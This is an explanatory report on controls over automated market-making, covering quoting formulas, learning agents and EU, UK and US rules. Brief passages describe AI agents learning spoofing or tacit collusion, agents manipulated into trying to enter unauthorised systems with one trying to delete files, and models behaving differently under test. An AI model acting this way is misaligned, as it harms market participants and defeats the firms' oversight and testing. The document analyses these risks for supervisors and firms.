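# Supervisory controls for automated pricing and spread-setting in trading firms

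## How software sets quotes and spreads, and where a firm can constrain it

In automated pricing, software sets the prices at which a trading firm offers to buy and sell. A program that does this without a person approving each price is a quoting agent. It posts a bid, the price at which the firm will buy, and an ask, the price at which the firm will sell. The difference between the two is the spread. The firm constrains the program with supervisory controls: limits on what it may quote, a way to switch it off, tests before release, and review of the trades afterwards. Firms and regulators designed most of these controls for programs whose pricing rule a person had written. Some quoting agents now learn the rule from data, and practitioners disagree about how much that matters.

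### How a market maker earns and loses money

A market maker is a dealer that stands ready both to buy and to sell the same asset. On an exchange, it does this with limit orders, each of which states a price and a size (Rao 2022, *Order Book Algos Chapter*). The exchange collects everyone's limit orders in an order book, and a trader who wants to trade immediately deals against the best of them. In currencies, the dealer often also sends prices directly to its clients. The usual reference price is the mid, the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask in the market.

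Suppose the dealer bids 99.95 and asks 100.05. If one customer sells it a unit and another then buys that unit, the dealer keeps 0.10. But customers don't always arrive in such pairs. If five in a row sell, the dealer owns five units, and a fall of 2 in the price costs it 10, a hundred times what it makes on one such pair of trades. *Dealing with the Inventory Risk* (2011) therefore frames market making as the choice of two quotes under limits on risk and on inventory, the position that the dealer's trades leave it holding.

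The other danger is a customer who knows more than the dealer. Suppose news is about to lift the price to 101, and a trader who saw it first buys at 100.05. The dealer has sold for 0.95 less than the asset will soon be worth. Firms measure such losses with markouts, which compare each trade with the mid price a set time later. The usual defence is a wider spread, which charges every customer a little more to cover the losses caused by a few. To manage inventory, the dealer can use a cheaper method called skewing, which shifts both quotes in the same direction. A dealer with too much stock lowers its bid so that fewer people sell to it, and lowers its ask so that more people buy.

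### The Avellaneda-Stoikov quote

How far to shift, and how wide to quote, are questions with a standard textbook answer. Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, set the informed trader aside and solved the inventory problem for a small dealer who takes the market's mid as given. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still treats their solution as a reference for the field. It has two steps. The dealer first works out what the asset is worth to it personally, given what it already holds. This is the reservation price, r:

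r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

It then places its bid and ask at equal distances on either side of r, with a total spread of:

γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k)

The symbols mean the following.

- s is the mid.
- q is the inventory in units, negative if the dealer has sold more than it owns.
- γ (gamma) is the dealer's aversion to risk. A larger γ means that the dealer will give up more expected profit for a steadier result.
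- σ (sigma) is the volatility of the mid, the typical size of its move over one unit of time.
- T − t is the time left until the end of the session, when the dealer values whatever it still holds at the mid.
- k is the speed at which customers vanish as a quote moves away from the mid. The model assumes that orders reach a quote at distance δ at the rate A·exp(−kδ), where A is the rate for a quote placed exactly at the mid.

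Avellaneda and Stoikov derived the formulas for a mid-price that moves randomly with no trend and a dealer who maximises expected exponential utility, which here amounts to disliking variance in final wealth. The formulas are approximations, which they obtained by expanding the exact problem around zero inventory.

Their simulation uses s = 100, σ = 2, γ = 0.1 and k = 1.5, over a session of length 1. At the opening, with no inventory, the reservation price r equals the mid-price. The first term of the spread is 0.1 × 4 × 1 = 0.40 and the second is 20 × ln(1.067) = 1.29, so the total spread is about 1.69 and the agent quotes 99.15 and 100.85. If the agent instead holds five units at the opening, the reservation price falls by 5 × 0.40 to 98 and the spread stays the same. The quotes become about 97.15 and 98.85, so the agent is offering to sell below the mid-price of 100.

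The software is working correctly. With these parameters, the paper's expressions imply that a dealer holding five units would be equally content with four units and an extra 98.20 in cash, because the smaller position carries much less risk. A sale at 98.85 therefore leaves the dealer 0.65 better off than the point of indifference. The ask can fall below the mid without an extreme position; at the start of the session, it does so at three units.

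A firm may still wish to forbid the 98.85 quote. If other dealers are bidding 99.95, the firm can sell to them at that price and has no reason to accept less. On an exchange, the matching rules soften the mistake because a sell order at 98.85 executes first against the best bids, at those bidders' prices, but a client who is streamed a price of 98.85 deals at 98.85. Anyone watching can also infer from the quote that the firm is long and keen to sell. Under a ban, the firm could still sell quickly in the model. In the simulation A is 140, so an ask held at the mid would still attract 140 buyers a session, enough to clear five units in about 1/28 of a session.

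Bad inputs are a stronger reason for outside limits than odd preferences are. If a faulty data feed reports σ as 4 when it is really 2, the shift per unit of inventory quadruples. With five units of inventory, the code quotes about 90.55 and 93.45, even though the code itself is correct.

The choice of γ matters nearly as much, and the firm has to make it because γ can't be inferred from market data. Avellaneda and Stoikov ran 1,000 simulations at each of three values of γ, comparing their strategy with a symmetric one that used the same average spread but always centred its quotes on the mid-price.

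| γ | Average spread | Profit, inventory-based (standard deviation) | Profit, symmetric (standard deviation) | Standard deviation of final inventory, inventory-based / symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.35 | 68.6 (8.7) | 68.8 (12.8) | 5.1 / 8.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.49 | 65.0 (6.6) | 68.4 (12.7) | 2.9 / 8.4 |
| 1 | 3.02 | 31.4 (5.0) | 44.0 (11.0) | 1.7 / 5.1 |

At γ = 0.1, the dealer gives up about 5 per cent of its profit and roughly halves the swings in that profit, a trade-off most risk managers would accept. At γ = 1, it doubles the spread its customers face and loses more than half its profit. Anyone allowed to change γ can change the firm's whole approach to the market, so a limit on γ constrains the agent as surely as a limit on the price.

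*Market Making under a Weakly Consistent Limit Order Book Model* (2019) notes that the 2008 paper also leaves out the minimum price step, the queue of orders waiting at the same price, order sizes and fees. Practical versions of the formula add safeguards. *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025), which adapts the formula to markets where people trade on the outcome of events, adds a floor under the spread, a cap on inventory, and a filter that widens or withdraws the quotes when orders suddenly pile up on one side. The filter is a crude protection against informed traders, whom the original model ignores. All of these safeguards are part of the pricing program, so the people who write the formula can also write the limits.

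### What different agents decide

Quoting agents differ in how much of the pricing decision a person has already made. From outside, they all look the same because each produces a stream of bids and asks.

With a fixed formula, people choose the equation and its parameters, and the software does the arithmetic. The same inputs always give the same quote, and a reviewer can recompute a quote such as 98.85 on paper.

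A fitted model may estimate some of those numbers from data, such as σ, k, or the mid in ten seconds, and pass them to an equation that people wrote. The equation stays fixed while the estimates change, sometimes continuously. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that drafts standards for wholesale markets, calls such models input modules. According to FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), practitioners cite them more often than any other use of AI in trading.

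In reinforcement learning, people specify a reward and a list of permitted actions, and the agent learns its pricing rule by trial and error. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) traces the approach to Chan and Shelton in 2001, whose agent set prices and sizes and received a reward that combined profit with a penalty on inventory. By 2019, Guéant and Manziuk had scaled a related method to a hundred corporate bonds at once, far more than the equation-solving methods can handle. Most such agents train on customers simulated by a model.

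The agent in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) takes as input only its last 40 observations of its inventory and the time, and outputs the distances at which to place the bid and the ask. Its reward at each step is the change in the value of its holdings minus 0.0001 times the square of its inventory, with a heavier penalty at the close. The penalty reflects the designers' aversion to inventory, as γ did, but the program does not fix the skew at a value such as 0.40 a unit. The agent learns the skew, so a reviewer has to run the agent to measure it.

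The agent's freedom depends on its action list, which varies widely between designs. In *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026), the agent can only place its quotes within one tick (the smallest permitted price step) of the market's best prices. A built-in rule keeps its ask above its bid, and the program suppresses the bid when inventory reaches the maximum. Under these rules its ask can never fall below the mid, so it could not place the quote in the worked example. Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, give their agent much more freedom. It spreads orders of varying size over several price levels and may also send market orders, which trade at once at whatever price is available. They tested it only in simulated markets, against traders who act at random, traders who react to the current imbalance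 of orders, and traders who follow the imbalance's recent trend. A limit on price alone would not constrain this agent's order sizes or its decisions about when to send market orders.

Language-model agents are even further from a fixed formula. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) follows Ding and colleagues in defining them as autonomous systems that use a large language model's reasoning for tasks such as predicting markets, building portfolios and assessing risk. Such an agent can read the news and act on it, and a person may have specified little beyond the goal. Whether it should also set the price is less clear. The simulated traders in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) use a language model to decide whether to buy or sell but a conventional rule to set the order price, because the designers distrusted the model's handling of numbers.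 That objection weakens as models improve. Speed is a more persistent problem, and FMSB gives it as the reason for keeping language models several steps away from the client. In February 2026, FMSB understood that no firm was using generative AI directly in trading. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reported in November that traders expect the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while.

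A learning agent is any quoting agent whose behaviour comes from data or feedback and may change with retraining or in use. FMSB argues that the risk of a trading model depends on the scope and complexity of its task rather than on the technique. The examples above partly support this, since a reinforcement-learning agent confined to one tick can do less harm with a single quote than a 2008 formula given the wrong volatility.

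### From data to price at a currency dealer

In practice, the pricing rule is one stage in a longer process. FMSB's first case study follows a hypothetical dealer in spot foreign exchange (currency for near-immediate delivery) that streams buy and sell prices to clients and trading venues. FMSB developed the example after discussions with its members.

The system first takes in market prices, the firm's own positions, news feeds, central bank data and analysts' reports. Language models condense the text into signals of sentiment or economic conditions. Controls at this stage cover how good the data is and how useful the signal is. Once a model has reduced a thousand news items to one number, staff can test that number like any other predictor.

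The next layer consists of analytical models that update on live data. Some predict prices or client interest, some compare the firm's positions with its appetite for risk, and others estimate the cost of executing a trade. FMSB places them under model risk management, in which banks validate a model before use and monitor its performance afterwards. Because these models change while running, FMSB also calls for checks that can detect faults in real time. Checks at this stage or the one before should catch the false σ of 4.

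The pricing algorithm then sets the quote. In the case study, reinforcement learning adjusts the skew of client prices as market conditions change. Simulation is the main control FMSB names for this stage, and FMSB acknowledges that learning so close to the market increases model risk. A firm can also build limits into the algorithm, such as a maximum skew or a rule that the ask may not fall below the mid.

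The last stage is the gateway, where automated pre-trade controls check each trade against limits on position, size and price. Some are soft blocks, which traders can override, and the rest are hard blocks. FMSB's central claim is that these controls sit outside the AI layer, so an error in the learned model does not carry over into the check. They are also coarse, so a gateway that rejects any price more than 5 per cent from the mid would stop the ask of 93.45 but let 98.85 through. FMSB describes the checks as acting before trades execute. If a dealer streams prices, a check at that point may refuse the deal after the client has already seen the bad quote. The check has to come before the stream to keep a bad quote from going out.

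FMSB, an industry body judging the kind of controls its own members use, concludes that the dealer's existing frameworks manage the risks comprehensively. One part of its reasoning is loose. The case study describes all the models as isolated inputs that do not directly trigger action in the market, yet the learned skew goes into client prices in real time, with only the gateway in between. The practical question for such a firm is therefore how far it can rely on the gateway.

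### The two main sets of rules

Regulation requires some of these controls. In the European Union the main text is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which practitioners call RTS 6. It applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, give clients direct electronic access to markets, or clear trades for others. It requires controls at every stage of an algorithm's life. Before each deployment, the firm must test the algorithm, set limits on prices, order values, positions and the number of venues, and then get authorisation from a person designated by senior management. During operation, it must run pre-trade controls, including price collars, which block orders outside a set price range, and caps on order size and the number of messages. It must monitor its trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds, and its exposure after the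 trade. It must also have kill functionality, which lets it cancel all its unexecuted orders at once.

The UK kept the regulation when it left the EU, and the UK version is part of domestic law, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's glossary entry *MiFID RTS 6*. In August 2025, the FCA published a review of how principal trading firms, which trade on their own account, were complying with it, according to *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys.

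The American counterpart is narrower, because it governs which orders reach the market and has little to do with how a firm develops or tests the algorithm behind them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), it applies to brokers and dealers that have direct access to trading securities on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private venue that matches orders much as an exchange does), or that provide such access to customers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), such a firm must reject orders that would breach preset credit or capital thresholds, and orders whose price or size suggests an error. The controls must be under the firm's direct and exclusive control, though it may allocate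 some regulatory checks by contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker or dealer. The firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

Neither the market access rule nor RTS 6 fits FMSB's currency dealer well. The market access rule does not apply to spot currency because it is not a security. European law does not ordinarily treat a spot currency trade as a financial instrument either, and RTS 6's pre-trade controls are designed for financial instruments and orders sent to trading venues, whereas this dealer also streams prices directly to clients. For much of that business, the firm has set its own limits at the gateway.

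## Three views on whether existing controls are enough for learning agents

How far the currency dealer can rely on its gateway depends on what mistakes a learning agent makes and whether a gateway can recognise them. There are roughly three views on whether existing controls are enough. FMSB and other industry bodies think firms' existing controls are enough if firms keep them up to date. The European Union's markets regulator thinks the existing rules are right but firms apply them unevenly. A deputy governor of the Bank of England doubts that rules written before such agents existed will be enough for software that plans and acts alone.

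### How autonomous quoting is now

In February 2026, FMSB reported that firms were not running AI in trading with full autonomy, meaning without human supervision or intervention. A program that changes its quotes thousands of times a day without anyone approving them is not fully autonomous in this sense if a trader watches it and can step in. Such quoting is routine. The European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA's) *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published the same month, treats professional trading without algorithms as the exception. According to FMSB, firms had not given an agent broad discretion to invest, trade and judge its own results. FMSB places that further in the future, although its list of uses that firms are exploring includes trading bots with the power to act on a person's behalf.

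In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, saw little evidence of generative AI in fully autonomous trading. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) adds that firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare instructions for execution. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, said the same month that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Both official accounts cite FMSB for the point, so they and FMSB's own statement amount to a single piece of evidence, which FMSB gathered by talking to its members. The traders in St. Clair's report of November 2026 also thought agentic traders were a long way off, but they were being asked about software that could replace them. None of these accounts suggests that firms had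 handed quoting over entirely to agents by the end of 2026. The evidence is thin, however, and a firm whose agent gave it an advantage would have little reason to announce it.

### Keeping existing controls up to date

FMSB starts its argument from the task that a model performs. A firm buying a large block of shares over a day at close to the market's average price may use AI to forecast prices and volumes, while ordinary code splits and schedules the order. However advanced the model is, its errors are forecasting errors, which firms have dealt with for as long as they have used statistics. A program that chooses the venue for each order makes a simpler decision, but very often and very fast. A bot that imitates a trader's judgement performs a hard task, even if it acts only a few times a day. A supervisor who ranked these three by the sophistication of their mathematics could easily worry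 about the wrong one.

Checks outside the model limit losses however the price was chosen. If the gateway caps each order at a value of 1 million and rejects any price more than 1 per cent from the mid, a single trade can lose at most about 10,000 against the mid, whether a formula, a neural network or a trader set the price. Position limits and limits tied to profit and loss restrict losses over a run of trades. A firm that trusts these limits can know roughly how much it can lose without completely understanding the model.

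From this, FMSB concludes that there is no clear need for a separate AI framework. Banks already validate their models under guidance such as SR 11-7 from the American bank regulators and SS1/23 from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, and that guidance applies to both regressions and neural networks. A separate framework would also have to define AI. Practitioners disagree about whether ordinary machine learning counts as AI, and FMSB expects technological change to make any regulatory definition outdated.

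FMSB accepts that the scale or novelty of a use could outpace particular guardrails, so its view depends on firms keeping their controls up to date. It lists questions for firms to ask about each use: whether it faces the market, how much it learns on its own, how badly an error would hurt the firm and others, whether the firm can reproduce its outputs, and whether the controls would catch a failure in time. It also says two changes would undermine its reasoning: a system that operates with no human supervision, and AI inside the control layer, since a control that learns could have the same faults as the model it checks.

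The industry made a similar argument to the FSB, which consulted in June 2026 on a set of practices for adopting AI. In a letter of 21 July, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked for a principles-based, technology-neutral approach that is proportionate to the risk. It did not want the practices, or the case studies that illustrate them, to become prescriptive requirements. Rules that name a technique do become outdated quickly. But technology neutrality helps only if the technologies fail in the same ways, and GFMA represents firms that would bear the cost of new requirements.

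### Two bond dealers with learning agents

FMSB tests its argument on a hypothetical case that is harder than that of the currency dealer. Two large dealers separately deploy reinforcement-learning agents to make markets in mid-cap corporate bonds, the debt of medium-sized companies. Each agent keeps learning from the results of its trades and from live market conditions, and adjusts its spreads, order sizes and quotes with little human input. The agents trade on some of the same venues at the same times.

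The first of three risks is that both agents react to the same event in the same way. If each normally quotes a spread of 0.50 around a mid of 100, and a signal leads both to widen to 1.50, a fund that has to sell receives 99.25 instead of 99.75. If both agents withdraw, the fund may find no bid. FMSB warns that this could amplify volatility and cause short, sharp price dislocations. Yet every quote in the example would pass a collar set at 5 per cent, and each dealer has reduced its own risk. A pre-trade control can block a bad order, but when an agent stops quoting there is no order to check.

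An agent may also misread its own effect on the price. Its buying raises the price, and it responds to the rise by buying more. The gateway's position limit eventually stops the buying, but the price may have moved a long way by then.

The last danger is that an agent trained to get good executions learns spoofing, a form of market manipulation, without anyone at the firm having chosen it. An agent that wants to buy could post a large sell order, wait for other traders to lower their prices, buy from them and cancel the sell order. Each order might be within its limits on size and price, because the offence lies in the pattern of orders. FMSB therefore calls for independent detective controls, which look for prohibited patterns of behaviour, and for two named people to be responsible for each agent: an owner of the code and a business owner who oversees how the firm uses it.

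FMSB maintains that the types of risk, though high, are the same as for any highly automated strategy, and that collusion between agents is no different in principle from collusion between two human traders. The comparison with human traders is weaker than it looks. Human traders who collude usually have to communicate, and they leave messages that compliance staff can search. Two agents could each learn, without communicating, that undercutting the other is unprofitable. Spoofing raises a similar difficulty for the claim that risk comes from the task and not the technique. A fixed formula spoofs only if a programmer writes the spoofing in, whereas a learning agent may arrive at it from an innocent instruction, so the firm may not know what its own strategy is.

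FMSB comes close to conceding this when it states that such autonomy would create challenges in the existing regulatory framework over how to test the system and whether the controls are "reasonably designed", a phrase that also appears in the American market access rule. The case is hypothetical, and FMSB does not report that any dealer runs such agents, but the concession matters because FMSB has the strongest case for leaving the framework alone. The gateway caps what a dealer can lose, but much of the harm in this example falls on the fund with no bid or the traders misled by a false order.

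### Applying the existing rules more strictly

European supervisors took up the subject after a much more ordinary failure. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup entered a far larger sell order than intended, and Nordic share prices fell sharply for a few minutes. In response, ESMA and the national regulators spent part of 2024 examining how investment firms ran their pre-trade controls. Most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, but they often implemented and governed them differently, and not always robustly.

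That history is a good argument for strictness. If firms still differ over basic checks on order size, more than a decade after algorithms took over much of the trading on exchanges, regulators may gain more from enforcing those checks than from inventing new ones. But the regulators in this exercise were studying a control against erroneous orders, so their findings are weak evidence of how a learning agent will behave.

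The result was the briefing of 26 February 2026, which ESMA issued under a power to promote common supervisory practice. It has little legal force, since neither firms nor regulators have to comply with it or explain why they don't. It may have more influence in practice, because ESMA encourages national regulators to use it when they authorise firms, review a group of them or inspect their offices. A firm whose regulator uses the briefing as a checklist will probably treat it as more than advice. ESMA (2026) said in its announcement that it might update the text as markets and technology develop.

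ESMA acknowledges that neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II, the wider EU law on investment services under which RTS 6 sits, specifically addresses AI. It reads the existing law as covering AI anyway, because whether the law applies depends on what the software does. Trading in financial instruments is algorithmic if a computer determines any parameter of an order, such as its price, timing or quantity, even if a trader approves each order before it is sent. Machine-learning models that influence an algorithm's decisions are also covered, even if they never send an order. A tool that only alerts a person to an opportunity is not covered, provided the execution is not algorithmic either.

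This reading matters for the input modules that FMSB finds most common. FMSB is reassured that these modules are a step removed from the market, but ESMA treats them as part of algorithmic trading if they help to determine a price. The two bond dealers would also be in scope if they were European investment firms, since corporate bonds, unlike spot currency, are financial instruments.

ESMA then points to two duties that let regulators ask about AI without any new law. RTS 6 requires a firm to assess and validate its trading systems every year, and ESMA wants regulators to check how that assessment deals with AI. RTS 6 also requires compliance staff to understand in general terms how the algorithms work, and ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable. The briefing also lists retraining a machine-learning component as a change after which a firm should consider testing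 again.

A firm that uses a third party's algorithm remains fully and solely responsible for compliance. It must understand and control the algorithm's design, testing and operation, and be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. This is demanding but feasible for a conventional execution tool. It would be much harder for a quoting agent built on a language model rented from an AI laboratory, because the laboratory would control the training and might change the model. Applying these duties strictly could in effect ban some agents, even if no regulator had decided to do so.

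The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap either. It places its heaviest duties on uses that it classes as high-risk. Algorithmic trading is not currently on that list, which is reviewed each year. A trading system may have to meet transparency duties if it deals directly with natural persons. For a dealer whose agent quotes to other institutions, MiFID II and RTS 6 remain the main constraints.

The difficulty with this position is that a rule can apply to a learning agent and still suit it badly. RTS 6 is written for algorithms that stay the same after a firm tests and approves them. Both bond agents change after every batch of trades. The dealers can't let the agents learn in use if every update requires a new test, but without any retesting, the approval soon covers a version that is no longer running. ESMA recognizes part of the problem and warns that small recalibrations can add up to a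 material, untested change, though it leaves each firm to decide how much change is too much.

### New arrangements for autonomous agents

Breeden began her speech of 30 June 2026, at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, by saying that the length of software task the latest models could complete had been doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. METR, the AI evaluator whose figures she used, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Skill at programming does not show that an agent can price a bond, but the trend supports her narrower claim that February's picture of what firms do may not last, and regulators usually take years to change a rule.

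Breeden's main argument is about the market as a whole. If agents respond alike to the same prompts or triggers, they could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives have drifted from the ones their designers gave them. She therefore asks whether the financial system can observe and contain what the models do together, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. FMSB's example of two bond dealers illustrates this better than anything in the speech. Each dealer could validate its agent, run a sound gateway and appoint both owners, and the two could still withdraw at the same moment. Neither can test for this properly because neither has access to the other's agent.

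She described several possible responses without committing to any. The Bank of England is running simulations with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which design features lead agents to herd. Authorities might want market-wide guardrails, similar to the circuit breakers that halt trading on an exchange. An agent's objective might also include public policy goals. If the reward already penalizes inventory, for instance, a designer could also penalize withdrawing quotes in a falling market. A dealer that did this alone would lose money whenever it kept quoting after its rivals withdrew, so it would have a reason to wait for a rule that bound everyone.

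Breeden noted that the existing legal frameworks are technology-neutral and were not written with autonomous agents in mind. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does, and said that more sophisticated governance and accountability "may be needed". That hedge is appropriate, because she gave no example of a trading agent that had defeated existing controls. She did give a reason to prepare before such a case occurs.

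The FSB has gone further in writing down what firms should do, though less far in departing from existing rules. It published the final version of its report on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the report recommends 12 voluntary practices. Four apply to the whole organisation:

- Senior leaders should align the use of AI with the firm's strategy and appetite for risk.
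- The firm should make clear who is responsible for it.
- The firm should bring AI risks into its existing risk framework and keep records of where it uses AI.
- It should revise all of this as the technology changes.

The other eight apply to individual uses. A firm should assess the risk of each use before and after deployment, choose technology that suits the purpose, look after the data, understand how the system reaches its results, monitor its performance, supervise it in proportion to its autonomy, protect it against cyber attacks, and manage the firm's own dependence on outside suppliers.

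Little of this is specific to trading, and none of it specifies how wide a dealer's price collar should be. The third practice is even consistent with FMSB's position, because it places AI risk inside existing frameworks. DIGIT reports that the FSB added considerations on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers after the consultation. In one case study, a large life insurer tested AI agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. A price collar does not protect against an agent that acts outside the trading system, so a dealer that gives an agent access to its files or risk settings also needs controls over that access.

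The FSB says that the practices are not an international standard. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden nevertheless expected the practices in the June draft to influence supervisors, and advised firms to measure themselves against them. The practices could therefore become requirements in practice without a formal rule, which is what GFMA wanted to prevent.

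### Where the views part

Nobody in this debate proposes removing the gateway, the kill switch or the test before release. The disagreements are about how much firms can rely on each control once the agent learns, and evidence could settle some of them.

- FMSB relies on limits outside the model to cap the damage from a bad price. ESMA accepts that a firm may write the checks on a market maker's quotes into the quoting code itself, which gives up some of that independence.
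- A kill switch works only if someone, or something, uses it in time. If Breeden is right that people cannot follow every action, the decision to stop may itself have to be automatic, and a dealer that stops quoting also withdraws from its clients.
- Firms have to write down what an agent may decide, and ESMA wants them to approve material changes. An agent that learns from each trade has no obvious point at which it becomes a new agent.
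- Both FMSB and ESMA put much of their trust in testing. Breeden cited evidence that some AI models behave differently under test than in real use.
- ESMA wants algorithms that a firm can explain. FMSB expects explanation to reach practical limits and would put the effort into monitoring outputs.
- Spoofing and tacit collusion appear only in patterns across many orders, so the case for leaving the framework alone depends on how well a firm's surveillance can find them afterwards, including patterns that no person intended.

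## Can limits outside the model contain a bad price?

A pre-trade control compares each order or quote with a limit the firm set in advance, and blocks it if it breaches that limit. FMSB's confidence in existing frameworks rests largely on such controls, which work regardless of how the agent arrived at the price. But they can stop only the errors for which the firm has set a limit, and they are only as reliable as the data they compare.

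### What each limit stops

A price collar blocks any price too far from a reference price, usually the mid. It stops large errors, such as the ask of 93.45 that came from a false volatility figure.

A minimum spread protects the firm from quoting too narrow a spread. If a bad fit puts k at 15 instead of 1.5, the second term of the Avellaneda-Stoikov spread drops from 1.29 to 0.13, which may no longer cover the losses that informed traders cause. A maximum spread protects clients from quotes too wide to be useful. But this limit can hurt the firm in a turbulent market, when dealers usually protect themselves by widening their spreads. A dealer already at the maximum has to accept worse trades or stop quoting.

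A maximum skew limits how far the centre of the two quotes may move from the mid. In the worked example, the dealer with five units centres its quotes on 98, 2 below the mid. A maximum skew of 1 would put the centre at 99 and the quotes at about 98.15 and 99.85. This raises the bid as well as the ask, and under the model's fill formula a bid 1 closer to the mid attracts about 4.5 times as many sellers. A rule meant to prevent cheap sales would therefore also lead the dealer to buy more of an asset it already holds too much of. A floor under the ask alone would limit cheap sales without raising the bid.

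A firm needs limits on both order value and order volume to prevent orders of the wrong size. A value limit depends on a price, so it fails when the price is missing, while a volume limit is the same whether a share costs 1 or 1,000.

Message limits cap the number of orders, changes and cancellations that the firm sends, which stops an agent stuck in a loop of replacing its own quotes. A repeated-execution throttle counts how often a strategy has run and, after a set number of runs, disables the system until a designated staff member turns it back on.

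Inventory and loss limits apply to many trades combined. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents for prediction markets that checks every order against caps on the single trade, total exposure, and all contracts tied to the same event. The system also closes any position that has lost more than a fixed share of its cost, and halts new positions when the account has fallen too far below its peak. With a 10 per cent threshold, for instance, an account that peaked at 100,000 could open no new positions below 90,000.

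The law requires some of these limits. The table is based on the UK version of Article 15 of RTS 6, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, and on the American market access rule in the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Limit | Error it stops | RTS 6, Article 15 | Market access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | A price far from the market | Required | Required |
| Minimum and maximum spread | A quote too narrow to cover losses or too wide to be useful | Not named | Not named |
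| Maximum skew | Quotes shifted too far in order to shed inventory | Not named | Not named |
| Order value and volume | An order of the wrong size | Both required | Size limit required |
| Message limit | A flood of orders and cancellations | Required | Not named |
| Repeated-execution throttle | A strategy that keeps setting itself off | Required | Not named, but the firm must reject apparent duplicates |
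| Inventory limit | A position that grows trade by trade | Covered by market risk limits | Covered in part by capital thresholds |
| Loss limit | Losses spread over many trades | Not named | Not named |

Neither text gives a figure for any limit. Both also leave the firm to decide on spread and skew, the quantities that a quoting agent adjusts most often.

The FCA Handbook's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* also requires trading venues, such as exchanges, to apply price collars and maximum order values and volumes to every order they receive. ESMA tells firms not to rely on these controls alone. A currency dealer that streams prices directly to clients has no exchange to catch a bad price that its own gateway misses.

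### A floor under the quote of 98.85

If the firm forbids any ask more than 0.50 below the mid, the agent with five units still calculates 98.85, but the rule raises the quote to 99.50. Each sale then loses 0.50 against the mid instead of 1.15.

The higher price attracts fewer buyers. The model's fill rate is A·exp(−kδ), where δ is the distance of the quote from the mid. Before rounding, the agent's ask is 98.845, so the rule raises it by 0.655. This cuts the agent's rate of sales to exp(−1.5 × 0.655), or about 37 per cent, of its former level. With A at 140, the rate falls from about 790 sales a session to about 296.

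The dealer still holds five units while waiting for the first sale. Over the average wait, one standard deviation of the change in their value rises from about 0.36 to 0.58. The firm accepts that extra risk to get 0.65 more for the unit. The extra risk is brief because the rule affects only two sales near the opening. Once the inventory is down to three units, the formula's ask is 99.65 even without the rule.

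The same floor has much greater drawbacks in a thinly traded market. With a hundredth as many customers, the average wait for the first sale would rise from about an eighth of a session to a third, and the standard deviation from about 3.6 to 5.8. A firm that copied the floor from a busy currency pair to a mid-cap bond would be making a different trade-off without noticing.

This calculation applies the fill formula outside its usual range. The formula describes how fewer customers buy as an ask rises above the mid, but both asks here are below the mid, where δ is negative. If other dealers bid 99.95, an order at either price would sell at once on an exchange, and a professional client streamed either price would buy and resell at a profit. The dealer might therefore sell about equally fast at 98.85 and at 99.50, so the 37 per cent shows the direction of the effect but not its size. This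 also suggests that the firm would do better to tie the floor to the best bid elsewhere instead of the mid.

A control can also block the quote. RTS 6 describes collars that block or cancel an order, and such a collar would leave clients with a bid of 97.15 and no ask. The dealer then couldn't sell the inventory that caused the problem, and an agent that resubmitted the same price would be blocked again. A sensible arrangement is a rule in the pricing software that moves the quote to 99.50, with a wider collar at the gateway that blocks anything the rule fails to correct.

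### Hard blocks and soft blocks

ESMA requires firms to have hard blocks and strongly recommends soft blocks. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who may override it. ESMA recommends that overriding the warning take some effort, such as entering the order again, so that traders don't do it by reflex.

ESMA does not accept a limit as a hard block if the trader or the desk can override it. A colleague's consent is not enough unless the firm has first reviewed the limit itself, with risk management and compliance taking part in any change. The trader also may not split a blocked order into pieces small enough to pass. These rules are strict because a trader who has entered a wrong order usually believes it is right, and will often confirm it after a warning. RTS 6 does allow a temporary exception for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, if risk management has verified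 it and a designated person has authorised it.

Trading, risk management and compliance staff should set the hard limits together. A desk that sets its own limits has a reason to make them wide, because it loses a trade whenever an order is blocked but loses nothing from a loose limit until something goes wrong. The FCA examined ten principal trading firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Many used an internal gateway to block any order that breached the controls. But some firms had not defined who owned the controls, and some compliance staff understood them poorly.

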